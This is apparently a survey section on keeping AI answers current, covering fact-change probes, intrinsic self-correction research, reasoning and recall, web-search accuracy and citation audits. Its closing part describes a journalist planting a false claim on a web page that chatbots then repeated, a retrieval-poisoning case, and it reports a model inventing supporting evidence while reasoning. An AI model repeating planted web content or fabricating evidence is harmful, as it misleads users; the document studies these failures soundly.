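A model could use how changeable a fact is as a clue that it may be out of date. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes on model activations to separate changeable facts, such as who someone plays for, from fixed ones. The probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on kinds of fact they had not seen in training, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier that saw only the wording. The models were small and dated from 2023 or earlier, but the results show that activations can carry this information.

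The strongest baseline in Elbadry and colleagues' study turns changeability into a score:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t-\tau)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of times per year that the post changed hands before the cutoff $\tau$, and $t$ is the date in the question. Apple changed its chief executive once in the 20 years up to the end of 2025, so $\rho$ is 0.05. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025, a question about who runs Apple in late September 2026 would score 0.04. A question about who coaches a football club that changed coach ten times in those 20 years would score 0.31. The formula would rank the club as much more urgent to check, although Apple had just replaced Tim Cook as chief executive.

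On posts that had changed hands at least once before the cutoff, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.709 and the probe had 0.905. On the rest, the baseline could do no better than chance, but the probe scored 0.777. The frequency of past changes therefore accounts for only part of what the probe picks up.

The training text may contain more specific clues that the formula ignores, such as term limits, announced retirements and how long someone has already served. Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf could not run again in November 2022, and articles from before the model's September cutoff covered the race to succeed him. In line with this explanation, the probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a public web corpus, and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. That corpus was only a stand-in for the models' own training text.

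The comparison with the baseline isn't entirely fair, because the probe learned from labels that recorded which posts had changed hands after the cutoff, while the baseline formula used only earlier history. The probe could have learned which kinds of post happened to change hands in those years. A better baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels with public information, such as the type of post, the country, the time in office and the date of the next election.

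Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects what each model has learned, not just the nature of the post. They gave pairs of models the same questions about changes that fell between their cutoffs, and the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels. A governorship that changed hands in January 2023 counts as changed for a model with a cutoff in 2022 and as unchanged for one with a cutoff in 2024. The two probes could therefore learn to treat the same clue in opposite ways, so the test doesn't rule out explanations based on the post.

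Assistants that can search may also be more likely to check facts that change often. Phukan and colleagues asked eight leading models for recommendations in which an obvious candidate had recently died or left office. At high reasoning effort, median accuracy was lower than on direct questions, by 27.5 points when the candidate had died and 15 points when they had left office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds office because offices change hands routinely.

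### Why conflicts were harder to detect

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect conflicts between old and new names, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. This doesn't contradict the results of Elbadry and colleagues, because the task was different. Every question in the conflict benchmark concerned a post whose holder had changed, so recognising that a post's holder could change was little help. The probe had to detect whether a particular model had learned both names and was favouring the wrong one.

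The probe's false alarms suggest that it relied on the type of post. In Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29% of the conflict-free questions about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, compared with 6% to 13% for the other posts. Conflicts were generally most common for heads of state and chief executives, but the type of post wasn't enough to identify which individual questions had one. Only six changes produced a conflict in all four models, so a detector also can't rely on one list of difficult facts for every model.

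The probe had only 123 to 399 conflicts per model to learn from. It also read the activations at the end of the question, whereas the probe for changed facts read them at the start of the answer, when the model had already chosen a name. Running both probes on the same questions and at the same token would show how much these differences matter.

A developer can reduce conflicts by adding a short date to every question, without detecting which questions contain one. Hossain and colleagues found that the date left the model's preference unchanged for 93% to 98% of comparable questions without a conflict, so this would do little harm in these models.

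## Can a model find its own factual errors by thinking again?

A user who doubts a model's answer will often ask the model to check it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction when the model revises its answer without outside feedback. Revisions based on a program's tests, a proof checker or a web search don't count as intrinsic because they use outside feedback.

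### What a second look can gain and lose

A model that reviews its answers can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. Let $a$ be its starting accuracy, $f$ the chance that it fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Its accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, with $f = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. It fixes 4 of its 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of its 80 right ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.76, even though it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

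Accuracy rises only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils, which means $(1-a)f > as$, or

$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Starting accuracy | $f$ must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $s$ |
| 80% | 4 times $s$ |
| 95% | 19 times $s$ |

A stronger model has to be more selective about what it corrects, and its errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which is plausible, but a comparison of so few models can't establish it.

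### Where the early gains came from

Several papers in 2023 reported large improvements from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with and without using the correct answers. When they used them, they stopped revision as soon as the model's answer was right. The last column of the table shows accuracy after two rounds of revision without using the correct answers.

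| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers as a guide | Revised, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Stopping at the right answer sets $s$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. It also gives the model information, because being asked to try again means the previous answer was wrong. In a multiple-choice test, even random guessing among the remaining options would raise the score.

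CommonSenseQA is multiple-choice, and its wrong options often look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues think that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards another option, much as a user's doubt might. HotpotQA is closer to factual recall because the models answered without documents, but that test had only 100 questions.

Some other gains came from weak first prompts. In one task, a model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. The Self-Refine method had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its first prompt left out instructions that appeared in the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put full instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

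Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for self-correction. When three copies of a model debated school mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy after producing nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same flaws across a much wider set of papers. They concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone in general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves, except in tasks where checking an answer was much easier than producing it.

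Later results are more positive but need the same caution. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests a problem with the first prompt or the scoring. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 11.2 points without outside tools and raised it by 7.2 points with them. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from any extra method.

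### Why some answers are easier to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared tasks by asking five models to answer and then revise without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition, such as "A or not B", holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

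The other tests in the table use multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which needs expert knowledge. $f$ and $s$ are calculated from the published counts of changed answers.

| Test | Model | Before | Wrong answers fixed ($f$) | Right answers spoiled ($s$) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
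| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

Only the two SAT results in the table are statistically significant on their own, although revision raised accuracy on every benchmark when Stav and colleagues pooled the five models. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to begin with. A gain like this doesn't show that a model can recognise its errors.

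The researchers also had two language models rate how easy it was to check answers in each BBEH task. Tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger average gains (rank correlation 0.65). This fits the SAT result, but the ratings came from language models, and none of these tests isolates the recall of simple facts.

In *Beyond Output Critique* (February 2026), Wan, Zhou and colleagues try to make checking easier by having a model restate the problem first. The model turns the question and its first answer into a template that lists the known values, the constraints and the type of problem, then uses the template to write a new answer.

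One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% with the template but fell to 25.5% with Self-Refine. In the formula, the template gave $f = 0.83$ and $s = 0.05$, while Self-Refine gave $f = 0.18$ and $s = 0.63$. Averaged over five tasks, the template raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 30% to 54% and that of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, from 69% to 72%.

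The tasks were puzzles, sorting, chess and competition mathematics, where the question contains everything needed to judge an answer. A template for "When was this person born?" would have a slot for the date but would not supply the date itself. Small models also improved considerably when Wan and colleagues gave them templates written by larger models, but this is outside help rather than self-correction.

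Small models can struggle to correct themselves even when they have the right answer in front of them. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on arithmetic and logic:

1. The model answered each question, and the researchers kept only the ones it got wrong.
2. They showed the model its reasoning, its wrong answer and the right answer, and asked for a hint that didn't reveal the solution.
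3. The model tried the question again with its own hint.

Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though correct answers couldn't be changed to wrong ones, and some of that gain may have come just from having a second try. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains and often contained repetition or irrelevant statements. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it can see the right answer will also fail when it can't. This doesn't strictly follow, because writing a useful hint without giving away the answer is a separate skill from finding a mistake.

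### A proof and a birthday

Mathematical proofs show how useful a reliable check can be. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

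Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and a proof checker can pick it out. The checker provides an outside signal, but it needs no information about the world beyond the rules of logic and the statement to prove.

If the same model lists all 365 possible dates for a birthday that was not in its training text, one of them must be right, but the model cannot work out which one by thinking further.

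Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this limit formally. Let $A$ be the right answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model generates while reasoning, and $\hat{R}$ its final answer. For a given question,

$$I(A;\hat{R}) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\hat{p})$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reasoning comes entirely from the model, so it can't contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least

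$$1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 365 possible dates and no information in the weights, the minimum error rate is 88%. That is lower than the error rate of a random guess, but it applies no matter how long the model reasons or how many answers it compares.

### Can thinking recover a fact the model already holds?

The theorem doesn't answer the objection that the weights may contain the right answer even when the model's first answer is wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

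A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (from the band to the club and back), getting each one right more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't stored. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions in the reverse direction.

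The objection is right for facts like these. But the benchmark covers only Wikipedia and deliberately leaves out facts that can change, so it doesn't show that a model would replace an old chief executive's name with a new one by thinking. The passages, which averaged 116 words, might also have let a model work out some answers it hadn't stored.

The models were also thinking before they answered, which is different from reviewing an answer afterwards. A model that has already written a wrong name has that name in its input and may continue from it.

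In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with simple questions that need no deduction, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows accuracy for a single answer on two sets of factual questions.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
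|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that stated facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement in a single answer remained when the reasoning was replaced with meaningless filler, apparently because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. More filler didn't always help, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

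The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Related facts seem to make the answer easier to recall. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers supplied the list with the tenth king left out.

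A model that succeeds within 100 attempts can produce the correct answer, but a user normally sees only one attempt. Choosing the correct answer from the 100 raises the same problem as the birthday example, though in this case the model may favour the correct one.

False facts in a model's reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71.1% of cases when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, and in 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The last row of the table shows the improvement from keeping only reasoning with correct facts. A model with web search checked those facts, so the improvement depended on outside information.

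### When more reasoning means more guessing

Turning on a model's reasoning can make its answers more accurate, but longer reasoning usually adds little. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models from 2025, without search, on three sets of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 gained over six points on SimpleQA when its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because it often couldn't finish reasoning at the lower limit. It gained nothing more at 2,048.

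Longer reasoning often made models more likely to answer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. In one case, it invented supporting evidence as its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and its answer was wrong.

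Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, but in 93% of the SimpleQA cases where an error disappeared, it had abstained instead of finding the right answer. Measuring only accuracy would miss both the drop in errors and the rise in abstentions. Longer reasoning did make GPT-5 mini more accurate when it had a search tool, because it could use the time to find new evidence.

### Asking about each claim separately

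A long answer gives a model many claims to check one at a time. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions about its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the best-known example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

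With Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names in such lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Hiding the draft while it answered helped, because it otherwise tended to repeat its mistakes. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions, where the model tended to agree.

The best version of Chain-of-Verification raised the share of correct names to 36%, mainly by removing wrong ones. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In the 2025 comparison by Tie and colleagues, the method raised average accuracy on HotpotQA by 2.3 points and lowered it on CommonSenseQA by 1.4. Both changes are small, the tests had only about 100 questions each, and short answers contain fewer separate claims to check.

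Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do this kind of check themselves. Each training example contains a first answer, a related question, an answer to that question, a second answer to the original question and a judgement of whether the first and second answers agree. If they don't, the model learns to abstain. The researchers left false answers out of the training loss so that the model would learn the checking procedure without learning the falsehoods.

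| Model, on trivia questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained to verify | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Abstaining when samples disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained to verify | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Abstaining when samples disagree | 54.9% | 6.9% | 38.1% |

The training more than halved the wrong answers in both models, but the share of right answers fell slightly. The models had become better at withholding wrong answers but not at correcting them. For Gemma, the training worked only slightly better than sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed.

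### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning could improve the corrections themselves. If the reward depends on the final answer, spoiling a right answer loses as much reward as failing to fix a wrong one, so training can both raise $f$ and lower $s$. S2R, one of the methods Wan and colleagues used for comparison, trains models in this way to check and correct their work as they answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such training can work for mathematics. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' own solutions to test whether the models would recover. All of them sometimes did, but success rates fell by an average of 61.6 points across every model except DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. R1 differs from the others in many ways, so its training may not be the only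 reason for the difference.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default. Telling them to think step by step helped on trivia questions, though it is unnecessary for mathematics. Training that rewarded correct answers led the models to recall more. The most useful reasoning need not be a logical argument, since anything that helps the model recall the right fact can work.

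Such training can only help a model recall facts already in its weights. Separate verification questions have the same limit. A model whose training text names only Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive would probably still name him after he had been replaced. When asked separately which company Cook runs, it would probably answer "Apple", so the outdated answer would pass the check.

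## How far does web search keep answers true and current?

A web search can supply a fact that is missing from a model's weights, which more thinking cannot do. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing passages from them in the model's input before it answers. A model whose training text names only Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive can then answer "John Ternus", because the new name is in its input.

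### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks "Who runs Apple?" on September 2, 2026, the day after Ternus took over. A chatbot with web search typically goes through six steps, and any of them can fail:

1. The system decides whether to search. Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so most products don't do it for every question. If the system treats this question as settled, the user gets "Tim Cook" from the weights.
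2. The model writes a query. "Apple CEO September 2026" will probably find the handover, while "Tim Cook Apple CEO" may mostly find older pages about Cook.
3. A search engine ranks the results. Just over 15 years of web pages name Cook as chief executive, and some of them may rank above yesterday's news.
4. The model reads passages from the top pages. An article from April says that Ternus will take over, which is easy to confuse with a report that he has.
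5. The model composes an answer from the question, the passages and its weights together. It can still output the old name when a passage gives the new one.
6. The system attaches links. A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it, even if the sentence is true.

If each of the first five steps worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of them would fail in about 10% of answers.

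None of these steps changes the model's weights. Unless the software stores the correction, it is lost when the conversation ends, and the system has to find the news again for the next user. A stored answer can also go out of date.

### Why ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly.

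Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). On January 5 it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches.

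The cutoff explains where the denial came from, since text from 2024 could not mention the raid, but the Tow Center is right that it isn't a sufficient explanation. No model had information about the raid in its weights that day, yet two assistants answered correctly.

Its own test is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI could have changed something in those two days, and by then there was far more news coverage to find. Marcus got a better result from ChatGPT within a couple of hours and guessed that OpenAI had patched the problem. A patch could well have changed when the system searches. The most direct evidence comes from a Perplexity spokesperson, who told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system used less computation on the question and may have relied on old data.

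Companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. If the decision depends on what the model has already learned, unexpected events are especially hard to catch. A model that has learned the date of an election might search to check who holds the office, but nothing written in 2024 could have alerted it to this raid.

### Same-day news in six languages

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well chatbots answer questions about the news with web search on. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in total. Six chatbots answered every question, usually within 24 hours of the story's publication.

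The questions asked for details, such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, India. Each question stated the current date and gave five options, including wrong answers that were close to correct. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
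| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. Four systems exceeded 90%. By comparison, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60% on a similar test, RealTimeQA, when it began in 2022, although its questions came from weekly English-language news quizzes. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

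Multiple choice makes the task easier. One question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia in 2023. GPT-5 found the number of licences, combined it with a population figure from 2019, and calculated about 6,050 licences per 100,000 people, although its two numbers actually give about 6,960. It then chose the closest option, 6,240, which was correct. Without the options, it would presumably have given the wrong rate.

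On one day in April, the researchers asked each question with and without answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the free answers. Accuracy fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The graders also marked replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect, so some of the roughly 29% marked incorrect were abstentions rather than false statements.

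### What the models could answer without searching

Suzgun and colleagues also switched search off for the US & Canada questions. Leaving out GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would give 20%. If a model can work out a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + 0.2(1-k)$$

An accuracy of 51% gives a $k$ of 39%, and an accuracy of 61% gives a $k$ of 51%. Models could answer so many questions about events after their training because new stories contain old background, such as the gun licence figures from 2023, and because a model that has learned a lot about a subject can often rule out some of the options.

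Grok 4 depended most on search, without which its errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. In its published instructions, xAI tells Grok, "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." That may be true of the whole product when its search works, but it isn't true of the model's weights. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude include a cutoff and a direction to say that its information may be out of date. Suzgun and colleagues rightly avoid attributing the differences in accuracy to these instructions, because the products also differ in training data and search engines.

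The researchers enabled search and asked for sources with every question, so this experiment shows how much search adds when a system uses it. It provides less evidence about how reliably chatbots decide to search.

### Finding the wrong page

The six chatbots made 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers. Three language models sorted the errors into eight types.

| Type of error | Share of errors | What happened |
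|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found too little relevant material, or none |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a page on the same topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information, but the scoring program couldn't read its answer |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or earlier knowledge |
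| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right page |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. The other six account for 426 errors, or 3.4% of all answers, so these systems seldom made errors once they had the right page. The exact shares are less certain, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and in 9.4% of cases each chose a different type. A search may also have failed because of the query the model wrote rather than the search engine.

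Some answers counted as source divergence may not be false. A Hindi BBC article put Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, while English maritime reports put it at 10–12%. Models that used the English reports were marked wrong because the test measured agreement with the BBC article. Their answers would mislead a user who wanted the article's figure, but might not mislead one who wanted the best estimate.

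Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Indian news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the systems often failed to find the Hindi report and answered from an English page with different details.

The results without search support this explanation. The models scored about 60% in Hindi, roughly the same as in English, so the gap appeared mainly when they searched. Search added 15 points to GPT-5's score in Hindi and 31 in English. Two features of the study may have widened the gap. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, and BBC Hindi carried more local stories, on which the models did worse in every language.

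### When the question contains a mistake

To imitate how people often misremember the news, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian stories and gave them to four models. For example, one article reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the count to the Heritage Foundation. The models could choose from five answers or "Insufficient information to answer", so random guessing would score 16.7%.

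| Model | Correct option | Pointed out the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions from the same service, these models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

The middle column is hard to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues count a response as correct if it either rejects the premise or recovers the real facts, but a caption in their paper equates a correct response with abstaining. Under that stricter rule, a model that explained who had really counted the policies and then chose 53% would be marked wrong, although its explanation would help the user. This may be one reason Claude noticed so many false premises but got fewer than half of the questions right. The last column therefore better shows whether a user would learn of the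 mistake, and even there the best model missed one in five.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Links let users check an answer, but their presence is only weak evidence that the answer is right. On Suzgun and colleagues' main set of questions, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited at least one in only 84.7% and ranked third.

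Audits have found many faults in how AI assistants cite sources. In the 2025 study by public broadcasters, the EBU reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports sourcing faults in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% of Copilot's and Perplexity's. The Tow Center compared eight AI search engines the same year and judged all of them bad at citing news, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

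Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The cited sources didn't support about one claim in nine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages and draw on additional searches. That could explain why a true claim has no link, but readers still can't check it from the sources shown.

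The figures of one claim in nine and 31% of answers are compatible because an answer can contain several claims. If an answer contains five claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (8/9)^5$, or about 45%, assuming the chances are independent. Length also helps to explain why some audits found far more errors than Suzgun and colleagues did, since a long answer has many chances to include an error, whereas a multiple-choice question tests a single detail. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which four leading chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

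Even perfect citations would only show that an answer matches its source, which may be wrong. The source for Gemini's answer about Elon Musk's arm, for example, was a comedian's column.

### Outdated pages

Old pages stay online after the facts change, many without a warning. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The charity reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Some also applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. An accurate, up-to-date page about English rules can still be the wrong source for someone in Scotland.

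Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a test of whether AI assistants know about recent changes. In July 2026, the search-marketing site asked 15 assistants, on their default settings, 50 questions in German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and the other six were controls whose answers had not. The site describes the types of question and gives many examples, but it does not provide the full list or its scoring rules. The counts, which the site calls directional, are useful mainly for the pattern of errors.

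The site counted 242 outdated or wrong answers out of 1,500 (16%). That total includes the controls, on which no assistant reported a change that hadn't happened. For the changed facts alone, the rate was about 18%. The errors were therefore concentrated among the facts that had changed, as we would expect if the assistants relied on old training data or old web pages.

An accurate but old report can lead to a false answer. Google AI Mode said that Germany's reduced restaurant tax rate of 7% had expired at the end of 2023. The rate did expire then, but Germany brought it back on January 1, 2026. ChatGPT gave the current rate when asked in German and the outdated one when asked in English.

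The site attributes the differences between products to how often they searched. Claude made no errors, while Copilot got 52 of 100 answers wrong even though it visibly ran searches. Copilot's result suggests that searching isn't enough if the system picks old pages or misreads new ones.

### Planted falsehoods

Search also lets anyone who can publish a web page influence a chatbot's answers. BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an article on his personal website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and described the result in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. The website article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it. The claim must have come through search, since the models' weights could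 not have changed in a day. It was also easy to spread because Germain had invented the subject, so no reliable page was likely to contradict him.

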